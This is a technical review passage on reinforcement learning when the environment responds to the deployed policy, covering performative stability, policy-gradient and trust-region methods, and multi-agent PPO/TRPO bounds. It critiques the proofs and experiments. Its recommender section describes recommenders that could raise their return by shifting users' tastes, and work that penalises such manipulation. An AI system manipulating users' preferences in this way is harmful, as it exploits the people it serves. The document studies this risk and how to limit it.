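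### Retraining until the policy is stable

Mandal and colleagues aim for stability, which does not require a model of the response. The agent deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, finds the best policy for that environment, deploys it and repeats. This loop may never converge, so they subtract a quadratic penalty from the objective, equal to λ/2 times the sum of squared occupancies. An occupancy is the discounted time that a policy spends in a given state taking a given action. The penalty favours policies that spread their time evenly and keeps the best policy from changing abruptly when the environment shifts slightly.

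In the two-action example, retraining with this penalty changes θ to

½ − 0.2θ/λ

or to zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.1 the agent ends up alternating between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. With λ = 0.4, each round halves the distance to θ = 1/3, where the agent earns 0.522. This is more than the unpenalised stable policy earns, but by luck: the penalty pulls towards an even split, and the optimum happens to lie in that direction.

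The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states whose response is limited in strength. Let ε_r and ε_p be limits on how much the rewards and the transition probabilities change per unit of change in the occupancies, and S the number of states. Retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

The distance to that policy then shrinks by a constant factor per round. Unlike in supervised learning, the constraints of the problem change whenever the transition function does, because the transition function determines which occupancies policies can achieve. Mandal and colleagues therefore prove convergence for the dual problem, an equivalent formulation whose constraints stay the same.

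A large enough λ satisfies the condition for any response of limited strength, but the penalty can then outweigh the reward. For a single decision in the two-action example, the theorem requires λ above 4.8, although anything above 0.2 works. At 4.8 the policy chooses the two actions almost equally often and earns 0.504. With ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p = 0.001, the theorem requires λ above about 190,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a whole run can earn at most 10, so the reward would have almost no effect on the penalised policy, which would spread its time as evenly as possible.

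A version that takes one gradient step per round is closer to ordinary policy-gradient training, but it also limits ε_p directly. With the same ten states and γ = 0.9, ε_p must be below about 0.00000014, and a larger λ does not relax this limit. When the agent has only samples, the theorem also assumes that the deployed policy visits often enough whatever the best next policy would visit. An agent that has never opened the workshop door would not meet this condition if the best next policy goes through that door.

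### Stability without limits on the response

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) points out that such limits are hard to verify and can fail, for instance when other agents switch abruptly between best responses. The alternative is a mixture of policies, in which the agent draws one policy at random from a list at the start of each episode and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

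The list comes from a rule called Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated return and rescales. This is the same update as maximising estimated return minus a KL penalty towards the previous policy, so Hedge is a close relative of the trust-region rules. In Mandal's first version, states that the policy visits more often get larger updates. After T rounds, the mixture of all T policies is *locally* stable up to an error of at most

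1/(1 − γ)² × √( S ln A / (2T) )

where A is the number of actions. Local stability means that no small change to the policies would raise the average return in the environments they have produced. The result holds for any response, including sudden ones. It is also slow: with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, bringing the error down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, takes about 35,000 deployments.

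This may be the most general guarantee available for a KL-penalised learner in a responding environment, but it does not ensure that the policy improves. In the p(1 − 2p) example, Hedge starts from an even split, p = 0.5, where A never succeeds. Hedge therefore never changes the policy, which is stable but earns no reward.

A policy can also be locally stable when another policy would do much better in the present environments. In Mandal's counterexample, an agent has to survive a series of stages, each with one safe action and one risky action. The environment always makes the safe action the one the deployed policy is less likely to choose. Suppose there are 20 stages, the risky action ends the run one time in five, and the agent mixes policies that slightly favour one action or the other, so that each action is the safe one in half of the episodes. The agent survives about 12% of the time,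 and changing its choice at any single stage gains nothing on average. Always choosing the same action would survive 51% of the time in those same environments, because in half of them every choice would be safe.

To rule out such gains, Mandal assumes that all the transition functions stay within a distance ε_P of some reference, however abruptly they change within that range. An unweighted version of Hedge then comes within γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability, plus an error that vanishes with time. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.0001. Mandal also proves that some error of this kind is unavoidable when the agent learns from a limited number of runs, with a lower bound of γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), far below the upper bound.

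### Adding the missing terms to the gradient

Basu and colleagues aim for the optimal policy. Taking their lemma to the limit of a very small step gives the gradient of the return with the response included:

∇J = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇r(s, a) + γV(s′) ∇ log P(s′ | s, a) ]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The other two measure how the rewards and the transition probabilities change with the policy's parameters. In the p(1 − 2p) example, with p as the parameter, the first term is +0.4 and the reward term is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. They add up to the true slope of −0.2.

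Their printed theorem has A(s, a) in place of γV(s′) in the last term, which appears to be a mistake. A(s, a) does not depend on the next state, and the probabilities of all next states sum to 1, so the term averages to zero. Metelli and colleagues' gradient theorem for configurable environments gives the correct weight. The algorithm, PePG (performative policy gradient), may avoid this problem because it estimates advantages from the rewards that follow in each recorded run, and those rewards depend on the next state.

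The agent also needs ∇ log P, which is harder to obtain. This gradient describes how the probability of each recorded transition would change if the agent's parameters changed. Basu and colleagues work it out for a family of environments in which the transition probabilities and rewards are known functions of the policy's parameters. The bank in their lending example would have to know how, and how strongly, the population reacts, or estimate this from several approval rules.

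Basu and colleagues say that PePG converges to performatively optimal policies, but their theorems leave an error that further training does not remove. For smooth responses, the bound on this error is

(1 + Cov)/(1 − γ)² × (L_r + L_P R)

Here R is the largest absolute reward, and L_r and L_P limit how fast the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. Cov is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy would visit a pair in the current environment to how often the current policy does. The error disappears if the environment stops responding. For the family with known functions, the remaining error is R/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy could earn. If rewards are never negative, every policy is within that distance of the optimum, including one that earns nothing. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect good performance in that case,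 and support for PePG has to come from experiments.

Even the exact gradient gives only the direction that increases the return locally, from the current policy. In the example where practice helps, the return is p² + 0.4(1 − p), which falls until p = 0.2 and then rises. An agent that starts at p = 0.1 and follows the true gradient ends at p = 0 with a return of 0.4, although p = 1 would give a return of 1.

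### Measuring the response by deploying nearby policies

Under stated conditions, the method in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) avoids this kind of trap without needing a model of the environment's response. The method is *zeroth-order*, meaning that it uses only measured returns. It picks a random direction in the space of policies, deploys the policy shifted slightly in that direction and then equally far in the opposite direction, and compares the two returns. Each shifted policy runs in the environment it brings about, so the difference in returns includes the effect of the response. Averaging over many directions estimates the full gradient.

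In the p(1 − 2p) example, the agent could deploy p = 0.29 and p = 0.31, which earn 0.1218 and 0.1178. The difference of −0.004 over a distance of 0.02 gives the correct slope, −0.2. But because successes are random, the agent needs about 53,000 episodes with each policy before the difference is twice its standard error. With p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, it needs only about 450 each. Policies that are further apart need fewer episodes, but they move the agent further from its present policy and make the estimate less accurate when the return is not quadratic in p.

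The agent then takes a *Frank-Wolfe* step. In each state, it finds the action with the highest estimated gradient and mixes the current policy with one that nearly always takes that action. Conservative policy iteration mixes policies in the same way. Every action keeps a minimum probability, so the test policies remain valid.

To remove the traps, Chen and Huang add a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy, which rewards varied choices. In the example where practice helps, a λ just above 0.1 is enough to leave a single peak, very close to p = 1. They prove that if the bonus outweighs the environment's response to the policy, any policy with no direction of improvement is optimal for the return plus the bonus. The condition is μ ≥ 0, where μ is a term proportional to λ minus terms for how strongly and how unevenly the rewards and transitions respond. If it holds, the method comes within ε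 of that optimum after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

In this example, the condition requires λ to be at least 4, about 40 times the value needed to remove the trap. At λ = 4, the method would settle near p = 0.54 and earn 0.48 excluding the bonus, less than half of what always taking A would earn. When transitions also respond to the policy, a larger λ may not help, because part of what is subtracted in μ also grows with λ. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the transition sensitivity would have to be below about two millionths, even if the agent visited all states equally often.

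Chen and Huang also assume that every policy spends at least a fixed share of its discounted time in every state. The locked workshop violates this assumption unless some runs start in the hall and some in the workshop. Every test policy also gives every action some probability, so the method eventually presses any irreversible switch.

### A trust region that tests the new environment

Trust regions can be adapted to an environment that responds. Du, Xie and Dong (2026, *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*) do this for supervised learning in which a model's predictions change the population it makes predictions about. They split the expected loss after the model changes into two parts, the new model's loss on the present population and the effect of the population's response. Existing data are enough to estimate the first part. To estimate the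 second, they change one parameter at a time, deploy each altered model and measure how much the present model's loss changes on the new population.

Their algorithm picks the best step within a set radius and deploys the result as a trial. It accepts the step only if the improvement measured on fresh data is a large enough share of the predicted improvement. Otherwise, it returns to the previous policy and shrinks the radius. TRPO's line search also checks a proposed step, but it uses the old policy's data, so it would accept every move from p = 0.3 towards 0.5, whereas a test on fresh data would reject them all. That test alone would leave the agent stuck at 0.3, because finding the improvement at 0.25 also requires the estimate of how the environment responds to the policy.

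With high probability, the algorithm finds a point where the slope of the loss is at most ε, after a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε². This point may not have the lowest loss. For a model with d parameters, each round involves d altered models and a trial, and the proof requires a number of samples per round that grows as d³/ε⁴. A network the size of the one TRPO used for Atari games would need more than 33,000 deployments per round. Du and colleagues suggest that populations may respond to only a few features of a model, which would reduce the number of deployments, and their tests indicate that the sample requirement is higher than necessary.

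They also warn that trial deployments affect real people even when the algorithm rejects the step. Going back to the old model restores the old population only if the environment depends on the current policy alone. This algorithm, PePG and the Frank-Wolfe method all assume that it does. But borrowers who closed their accounts during a trial, for example, may not return when the bank withdraws the rule.

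## Experiments in environments that respond to the policy

The proofs show that a trust region can fail when the environment responds to the policy. Experiments could show how often this happens, but the existing ones mostly test other methods. They use small simulations in which the researchers specified how the environment responds, and none compares TRPO, clipped PPO and KL-penalised PPO. They do show how retraining behaves when each new policy changes the data for the next one.

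### A learner and a follower on a grid

Mandal and colleagues tested their retraining methods in a grid world where two agents move one piece from a starting cell to a goal. At each step, the learner picks a direction and the follower either accepts or overrides it. Visiting a cell carries a penalty of 0.01 for most cells, 0.02 for some, and 0.5 for hazards. The follower receives a further penalty of 0.05 whenever it overrides. It plans on a slightly altered map, so the two agents sometimes act on different hazard locations.

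Each time the learner deploys a policy, the follower calculates how good each of its options is against that policy and chooses among them with a softmax. This changes the learner's transition function, so choosing the same direction now leads to different cells with different probabilities.

A parameter β controls how sharply the follower responds to differences between its options. If it had only two options and one was better by 0.05, the follower would choose the better one 62% of the time at β = 10 and almost always at β = 200. If a small policy change reversed the difference, the follower would choose that same option 38% of the time at β = 10 and almost never at β = 200.

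Retraining with a penalty of λ = 1 did not converge at β = 200, where the environment responded too abruptly. At β = 10 it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the learner took one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem, it converged with small steps and diverged with large ones. When the learner used sampled runs instead of full knowledge of the environment, it ended up near the stable policy, and closer to it when each round had more runs.

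These results are more encouraging than the theorem. On a grid of 64 cells with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the theorem guarantees convergence only if the sensitivity of the transition function, ε_p, is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and any noticeable response by the environment would exceed that.

The main measure was how much the learner's occupancies changed from one round to the next. A learner can settle on a bad policy, and here the penalty makes that more likely. A policy that follows a fixed path without revisiting a cell has occupancies of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, so at λ = 1 its penalty is 2.6. Walking over ordinary cells forever reduces the return by only 0.1 in total. The learner can therefore gain more by spreading out its visits than by heading for the goal. The finding that the learner settles when it takes small steps is also not evidence that those steps improve the return once the follower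 has responded.

### Three retraining schedules

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, the follower adjusts slowly. After each deployment, its new policy is

w × softmax response + (1 − w) × its previous policy

With w = 0.5, an eighth of the follower's original behaviour remains after three deployments of the same learner policy. With w = 0.15, 61% remains. The experiment compared three schedules, with 1,000 sampled runs per deployment and 20 trials of each schedule:

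| Schedule | When the learner retrains | Data for each retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | After every deployment | 1,000 runs |
| Delayed retraining | After three deployments of one policy | 1,000 runs, from the last deployment |
| Mixed delayed retraining | After three deployments of one policy | Up to about 2,700 runs, from all three deployments |

Mixed delayed retraining settled fastest at both speeds of response. It gives slightly more weight to later deployments, but increasing this weighting had little effect. It kept its advantage at w = 0.85 and w = 0.95, although the researchers had expected repeated retraining to do better when the follower adjusts quickly. They attribute the result to the larger amount of data, which reduces noise. At w = 0.95, the older data are also hardly out of date, because the follower makes 95% of its adjustment during the first of the three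 deployments.

The measure was again stability, calculated by comparing each round's occupancies with the average of the last ten in the same run, after almost 12,000 deployments. A learner that never changed its policy would have scored perfectly. The paper's introduction says that mixed delayed retraining also finds better solutions, but its appendix reports similar returns for all three schedules. Mixed delayed retraining is useful if each retraining is resource-intensive or disruptive, but these results do not show that it finds a better policy.

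### Optimal policies against stable ones

Basu and colleagues used an 8 × 8 version of the same grid world to compare their performative policy gradient, PePG, with two methods that seek stability. The follower responded immediately. Each method ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 sampled runs per round, and the researchers repeated this with 20 random seeds:

| Method | Final return | Change in occupancies between rounds | Seconds per round |
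|---|---|---|---|
| PePG | About 18 | About 10⁻² | 11.7 |
| PePG with an entropy bonus | About 11 | About 10⁻² | 10.6 |
| Mixed delayed retraining | Little improvement | Mostly 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ | 24.3 |
| Repeated retraining | Near 0 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | 13.0 |

The returns in the table, which seem to clearly favour PePG, do not fit the description of the environment. Every reward that Basu and colleagues list is negative, so no policy could earn more than zero. The entropy bonus they used could raise the second method's score by as much as 28, but plain PePG has no such bonus, so its return of 18 must come from a different reward or scale, which they do not explain.

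The result for repeated retraining is also odd. Its occupancies stayed the same to within rounding error, although fresh samples should change its solution slightly in every round, as they did in Mandal and colleagues' experiments. This baseline may therefore have stopped learning at the start. PePG also uses the derivatives of the environment's response, which the retraining methods do not have. For these reasons, the experiment is weak evidence that PePG finds better policies, and it gives no reliable estimate of the size of any advantage.

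A separate test ran PePG for 100 rounds at different learning rates. The highest rate, 0.5, gave the highest return, about 4, but also the largest differences between seeds. The test does not show whether a limit on each update would help.

Chen and Huang built an even smaller test, with five states and four actions, in which an action's reward equals its probability under the deployed policy. Every action earns 0.25 if the policy takes each one a quarter of the time, and an action earns 1 if the policy always takes it. With γ = 0.95, the uniform policy has a return of 5 and any deterministic policy has a return of 20. These returns exclude the entropy bonus that both methods in the test received.

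The baseline in this experiment retrained with the natural policy gradient, whose update direction TRPO also uses, so this experiment comes closest to testing a trust-region method. The baseline started at the uniform policy and never left it. All four actions earn the same there, so every advantage is zero, and TRPO or PPO with exact advantages would also have stayed there. The entropy bonus makes the uniform policy even harder to leave. If each round of retraining solved its problem exactly, a slight preference for one action would halve each round.

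Chen and Huang's zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe method left the uniform policy and reached a much better one. But the four actions are interchangeable at the uniform policy, so the true gradient is zero there even with the response included. A Frank-Wolfe step has a fixed size however small the gradient is, and tiny differences between the measured returns were enough to choose a direction. Starting there therefore makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from measuring the response. A start slightly away from the uniform policy would have been a cleaner test, because exact retraining would then have moved back towards the worse policy.

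### The lending simulation

Basu and colleagues also simulated the bank whose approval rate changes the average credit score. Scores follow a normal distribution, and applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay. The bank gains a fixed amount from each repaid loan and loses a fixed amount on each default. The simulation compares the best approval threshold for the original applicants with the best one after the population responds.

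The two thresholds gave different average profits at β = 0.5, where β is now the strength of the population's response. The published plot covers profits from about 0.10 to 0.16 per applicant, so the gap is at most a few hundredths. This comparison of two targets shows that ignoring the response can cost the bank money, but it does not test whether a bank could learn the better threshold from its own records.

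If the population settles, β affects how quickly it adjusts but not where it ends up. For any β above zero, once the average score stops changing, it equals f(approval rate), the population's full response. At β = 0.01 and a constant approval rate, 90% of the original gap between the average score and f(approval rate) would remain after ten rounds, and less than 1% after 500. A bank running a short trial could therefore conclude that the response is negligible, even though its eventual effect would be as large as at β = 1.

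### Environments that someone configures

Metelli and colleagues tested Safe Policy-Model Iteration, which uses their bound on joint changes to the policy and the transition function. Each round, it mixes the policy with a target policy and the transition function with a target transition function, choosing both mixing weights to maximise the guaranteed improvement. The best weights always leave either the policy or the transition function unchanged, or move one of them all the way to its target.

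In the first problem, a student assigns numbers to letters to satisfy statements such as "A + C = 3", and the algorithm can adjust how many letters the teacher's statements contain. In the simplest version, with two letters that could be 0 or 1, the algorithm trained the student first and then adjusted the teacher. It did better than a variant that had to alternate between the two and a variant with a looser bound based on the largest change in any state. Changing both the student and the teacher also gave a higher final return than changing only one. In a version with values up to 3, however, the algorithm was not the fastest, because it chooses its steps from local information.

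The second problem uses a racing simulator in which a driver learns to reach the finish line quickly while the algorithm adjusts the car. On one track, the algorithm could change only the car's stability. It chose maximum stability at high speed while the driver was still learning, then moved to a mixed setting. The final return was only slightly higher than from training the driver first and adjusting the car afterwards. On another track, the algorithm could also adjust the engine. The return was zero until the driver could reach the finish line, then rose quickly. The algorithm settled on high stability and an intermediate engine setting.

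These results show that an improvement bound can guide useful steps even when the transition function changes. But the algorithm chose among transition functions it knew in advance, and neither the teacher nor the car reacted to the policy on its own.

### Changes on a timetable

Evidential PPO (2025) is a version of PPO that also estimates how uncertain its value estimates are. It outperformed PPO and other on-policy methods on simulated robots whose dynamics change at regular intervals. Its designers argue that a value network must stay able to learn after the dynamics change, and that the agent should explore where its value estimates are uncertain.

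These tests can show how quickly PPO recovers from a change and whether outdated value estimates slow its recovery, but not whether PPO's own updates make the environment worse, because the same changes would occur under any policy.

In the earlier example, action A succeeds with probability 1 − 2p, which is 40% at p = 0.3. If a scheduled change had cut A's success rate to 40% instead, PPO would receive the same data at p = 0.3 and make the same update. That update would raise the return under the scheduled change but lower it in the earlier example.

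### Limiting the change in users' tastes

Recommendation systems are the most common real-world example in this literature. Mandal and colleagues cite Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), who found that training a recommender on users' reactions to earlier recommendations can make users behave more alike and serve them less well. That study also used simulated users, so it is better evidence of how the feedback could work than of how strong it is on a real platform.

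*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) limits the change in users' preferences instead of the change in the policy. A model trained on past interactions predicts how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The designer defines a "trust region" of safe shifts, for example those that would happen without the system's influence, and training penalises the recommender for causing shifts outside it. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

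A limit on policy change can fail to prevent such shifts. Suppose a system shows a user either a political video or a cooking video each day, with equal probability. The user's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 1 after a political video and falls by 1 after a cooking video. Raising the probability of a political video to 0.57 gives a KL divergence of 0.0099, just within TRPO's usual limit. The user's interest then rises by an average of 0.14 points a day, or about 51 points in a year. Replacing every cooking video with a different cooking video would make the KL divergence infinite but would not affect the user's interest in politics.

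The approach of Carroll and colleagues also addresses a problem with performative optimality. A recommender that correctly predicts its effect on users can increase its return by making their tastes easier to satisfy. PePG and the Frank-Wolfe method would favour such changes because they maximise the return with the users' response included. Restricting the shift in tastes prevents this only if the predictions are accurate for recommenders that have never run and the designer has defined a safe shift well.

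### What an assumed response can establish

A small simulation can disprove a general claim. Chen and Huang's example shows that a stable policy can be far from optimal, and no larger experiment could overturn that. Simulations are also useful for checking whether an algorithm works as intended, because researchers can calculate the right answer. This kind of check revealed the unexplained returns in the PePG experiment.

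Simulations of this kind cannot show how strongly real borrowers, drivers or users respond. The follower in the grid world knows the learner's exact policy, never leaves, and changes its behaviour according to a smooth formula. The convergence theorems also assume a smooth response, so the experiments mostly test the theorems where they are most likely to hold. The failure at β = 200 may be more relevant to people who all switch at once when a rule crosses a threshold.

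The experiments are also not fully independent, because three of the papers use the same grid world with the same costs. Basu and colleagues call it the only benchmark available for this problem. To measure a real response, an operator would have to deploy several policies, for example in randomly chosen regions, and wait for people to adapt.

### The missing comparison of trust-region rules

A calculation can indicate what a comparison of trust-region rules might find. It uses the example where A succeeds with probability 1 − 2p, starts at p = 0.3, and gives each rule exact advantages and fresh data after every update. TRPO has a KL limit of 0.01, PPO has ε = 0.2 and stops as soon as its objective becomes flat, and the KL penalty has a fixed coefficient of 1.

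| Update | TRPO: p and return | Clipped PPO: p and return | KL penalty: p and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30, 0.120 | 0.30, 0.120 | 0.30, 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.098 | 0.44, 0.053 | 0.40, 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.055 | 0.55, 0 | 0.45, 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.51, 0 | 0.55, 0 | 0.47, 0.025 |

All three rules lower the return at every update until it reaches zero, except that with the KL penalty it only approaches zero. Updates with the penalty slow down near p = 0.5 because A's success rate shrinks there, which also reduces the surrogate's slope. These differences in speed depend on the settings, so the table does not show that one rule is safer than another. The example is also deliberately unfavourable.

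An experiment could test whether the same thing happens with neural networks and noisy data. It would run TRPO, clipped PPO and KL-penalised PPO in the grid world, with several values of β and several speeds of response. These three methods would be tuned to produce the same average KL divergence per update. The experiment would also include an unconstrained policy gradient and a method that estimates the environment's response. Each method would get the same number of deployments and several dozen seeds.

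The most informative measurement would be to run the new policy twice after each update, once against the follower's old behaviour and once after the follower has responded. The researchers could do this because the simulator can freeze the follower. The first run would measure the gain that the improvement theorem covers, and the difference between the two would measure the effect of the response. Repeating the experiment with a KL limit ten times as tight would test the central prediction. Tighter limits should make harmful updates rarer if the surrogate's error is the main problem. If the follower's response is the main problem, harmful updates should remain about as common, but each should cause a smaller loss.

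## Several learners and changing numbers of controlled parts

The members of a team all learn from experience, so each learner's surroundings keep changing even though the rules of the world stay the same. The follower in the grid world, by contrast, responds by a fixed formula.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that agents updating at the same time can lower their shared reward even when each stays within its trust region. In their example, two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and both receive the product of the two numbers as reward. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. A KL limit of 0.5 lets each agent move its mean by up to 1. The first agent raises its mean to 0.75, and the second lowers its mean to −0.75. Either change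 alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but together they lower it to −0.56.

A tighter KL limit of 0.01 would have prevented this, because each mean would move by 0.14 and the expected reward would rise to −0.012. Since both agents share a reward, their gains add to first order, and the conflict comes only from the product of the two changes, which is quadratic in the step. A team with a shared reward is therefore better off than an agent in a responding environment. If we treat the team as one agent with a joint policy, its environment is fixed, and TRPO's improvement theorem applies directly.

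This protection does not hold when agents have different rewards. Suppose the second agent instead receives the negative of the product, and the means are 0.5 and 0.25. If the first agent raises its mean by 0.1 and the second lowers its mean by 0.1, the first agent's expected reward falls from 0.125 to 0.09, a loss of 0.035. With steps of 0.01, the loss is 0.0026. The loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, so no limit on step size guarantees the first agent an improvement.

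### How small limits combine

IPPO and MAPPO, two widely used versions of PPO for teams, calculate a separate probability ratio for each agent. IPPO estimates advantages from each agent's own observations, while MAPPO uses a value estimate based on the whole state. When agents choose their actions independently in each state, the ratio for the joint action is the product of their separate ratios. If ten agents each reach a ratio of 1.2, the joint ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. To keep the joint ratio within 1.2, each of the ten ratios would have to stay within about 1.018.

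Such extreme products are rare, because an update usually makes some of the recorded actions more likely and others less likely. But the agents' KL divergences always add up. Ten agents that each use a KL limit of 0.01 can move the joint policy by a KL divergence of up to 0.1. The joint total variation is at most the sum of the agents' total variations. At γ = 0.99, the improvement theorem requires a joint total variation below about 0.005, or 0.0005 for each of ten agents if they share it equally.

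### A bound for separate ratios

Sun, Devlin and colleagues tried to prove an improvement guarantee for separate ratios in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2023). They considered how the transition probabilities of one agent's local state change when the whole team updates. Replacing the old policies with the new ones, one agent at a time, splits the total change into one part per agent.

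Suppose the cleaning robot tries the workshop door with probability 0.5, and a second robot holds it open with probability 0.9. Policy updates change these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.8. The cleaning robot's probability of moving from the hall to the workshop then rises from 0.45 to 0.48. Its own update contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its partner's contributes 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06. Sun and colleagues call the robot's own contribution endogenous and its partner's exogenous. The single-agent proof covers only endogenous change.

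Their Theorem 3.7 covers both. For agent k in a team of N,

J(new_k) − J(old_k) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × [ Σ U_j − 2Nγξα/(1 − γ) ]

U_j is the surrogate gain from agent j's update, and ξ is the largest absolute advantage. α is the sum over all agents of the total variation distance between each agent's old and new policies, averaged over the states that agent k visits.

The penalty is linear in α, and the surrogate gains together cannot exceed 2ξα. The bound can therefore be positive only if

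γ < 1/(N + 1)

| Agents | Largest γ at which the bound can be positive | Penalty relative to the largest possible gain at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 99 times |
| 2 | 0.33 | 198 times |
| 10 | 0.09 | 990 times |
| 27 | 0.04 | 2,673 times |

At commonly used discount factors, the bound is never positive, however small the update. The theorem does not imply Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a small enough α gives monotonic improvement.

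The problem comes from one line of the proof, which replaces expected advantages that shrink with the step with a constant, as Achiam's general algorithm does. Restoring the missing factor would make the penalty quadratic. The bound could then be positive if the agents' largest total variations added up to less than (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is again about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Even then, the theorem would apply only to agents with interchangeable states and actions, because it evaluates agent j's policy on agent k's states and actions.

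### Clipping range and team size in StarCraft

Sun and colleagues also recommend shrinking the clipping range as the team grows. This recommendation doesn't depend on their theorem, since the joint policy can change more when more agents update their policies. They tested it in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of units fights opponents controlled by the game and each unit acts on its own observations.

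With ε fixed at 0.1, the summed total variation grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Early in training, it was below 0.3 on maps with few agents and above 0.5 on maps with many. An ε of 0.1 gave the highest returns on all four maps in the main comparison. With values of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon levelled off, especially with 10 or 27 agents. For those team sizes, Sun and colleagues recommend values such as 0.03 to 0.08. A value of 0.01 could be too small for teams of five or eight to improve effectively.

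These experiments are reasonable evidence for tighter clipping in larger teams, at least in this game. They don't support an improvement guarantee, because a summed total variation of 0.3 to 0.5 is 60 to 100 times the limit at γ = 0.99. As in single-agent PPO, clipping did not keep the ratios within 1 ± ε. After many passes over the same data, individual ratios exceeded 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3.

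Sun and colleagues also compared clipping each agent's ratio separately with clipping the joint ratio. Agents trained with joint clipping won more battles at the same ε, even when there were 27 of them, and the gap was larger at ε = 0.5. But the same ε is a much tighter limit when it applies to the joint ratio. At ε = 0.1, 27 separately clipped agents could reach a joint ratio of 13. Joint clipping may have done better only because it was stricter, and a fairer test would have allowed the same total change in the joint policy under both methods.

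IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on four maps, which suggests that the choice of value estimate mattered less here than the limit on the update.

### Updating one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues avoid the conflict between simultaneous updates by having the agents take turns. Their method relies on the fact that the advantage of a joint action exactly equals the first agent's advantage, plus the second agent's advantage given the first agent's action, and so on through the team. In the product game, one agent raises its mean to 0.75 as before. The other then calculates its gain using this new mean and raises its own mean to 1.25, which brings the expected reward to 0.94.

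For any new joint policy, they prove that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ [ L_m − C × KL_max,m ]

L_m is the surrogate gain from agent m's update, given the updates of the agents before it. KL_max,m is that agent's largest KL divergence in any state, and C is the constant from TRPO's theorem. An agent can make its own term zero by keeping its old policy, so if each agent in turn maximises its own term, the sum cannot be negative and the return cannot fall. The KL penalty is quadratic in the step, so small steps can improve the policy.

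If the order of updates is random and every order can occur, the policies also approach a set of Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the shared return by changing its policy alone. The return can still be poor compared with what the agents could get by changing their policies together. For example, suppose the second robot has to stop sweeping to hold the door. If it almost never holds the door, the cleaning robot has no reason to try the door, and if the cleaning robot almost never tries, the second robot has no reason to stop sweeping.

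The practical versions are HATRPO, which uses TRPO's average KL limit for each agent, and HAPPO, which uses clipping. Both need only one estimate of the joint advantage, which each agent multiplies by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated. The product of these ratios can again become large, which here adds noise. If nine agents have each reached a ratio of 1.2 on a sample, the tenth weights that sample by 5.2. Both methods also depart from the proof in the same ways as TRPO and PPO. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives them a more direct theoretical basis by showing that both objectives are instances of a general scheme called mirror learning.

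On three StarCraft maps, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate, so the maps were too easy to show which was better. Kuba and colleagues then used a version of MuJoCo in which separate agents control the parts of one robot, such as the legs of the four-legged Ant. HATRPO and HAPPO outperformed IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG, an older method that does not limit updates in this way. Their lead grew with the number of agents, which reached 17 in Humanoid. HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost every task, which Kuba and colleagues attribute to its stricter KL limit.

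Two other differences may explain part of the lead. First, IPPO and MAPPO gave all agents one shared policy, which can severely limit them when they need different roles. Kuba and colleagues prove this for a game in which half of the team must choose 0 and the other half 1, in one of two fixed arrangements. Ten agents with a shared policy succeed at most 0.2% of the time, while separate policies can always succeed. Second, HATRPO's KL limit varied by task from 0.0001 to 0.001, whereas the clipping range stayed at 0.2 for every team size. With 17 agents and a limit of 0.0007 each, HATRPO's total KL divergence could reach about 0.012, close to TRPO's usual limit for a single agent.

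HATRPO gives every agent the same KL limit, even if some have much more to gain from an update. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2025) instead divides a fixed total unequally among the agents. For small steps, an agent's gain grows with the square root of its KL limit. If one agent gains three times as much as another under the same limit, a nine-to-one split raises their combined gain by about 12% over an equal split. One of the paper's two methods calculates the best split, and the other ranks agents by expected gain per unit of KL divergence. Both improved on HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%, and results varied less with the calculated split.

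### Several learners in a responding environment

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies several learners in an environment that responds to their joint policy. In a *potential game*, when any one agent changes its policy, a single function shared by all agents changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. The simplest case is a team with a shared reward. The agents reach a *performatively stable equilibrium* when none of them can gain by changing its own policy in the environment their joint policy has produced. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the strength of the environment's response is limited.

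In an analysis of gradient ascent with several agents, the environment's response to each update causes a loss that is linear in the size of the policy change. As with a single agent, smaller steps do not solve this, because they reduce the gain in the same proportion as the loss. Improvement is therefore guaranteed only while the gradient is large relative to the environment's response.
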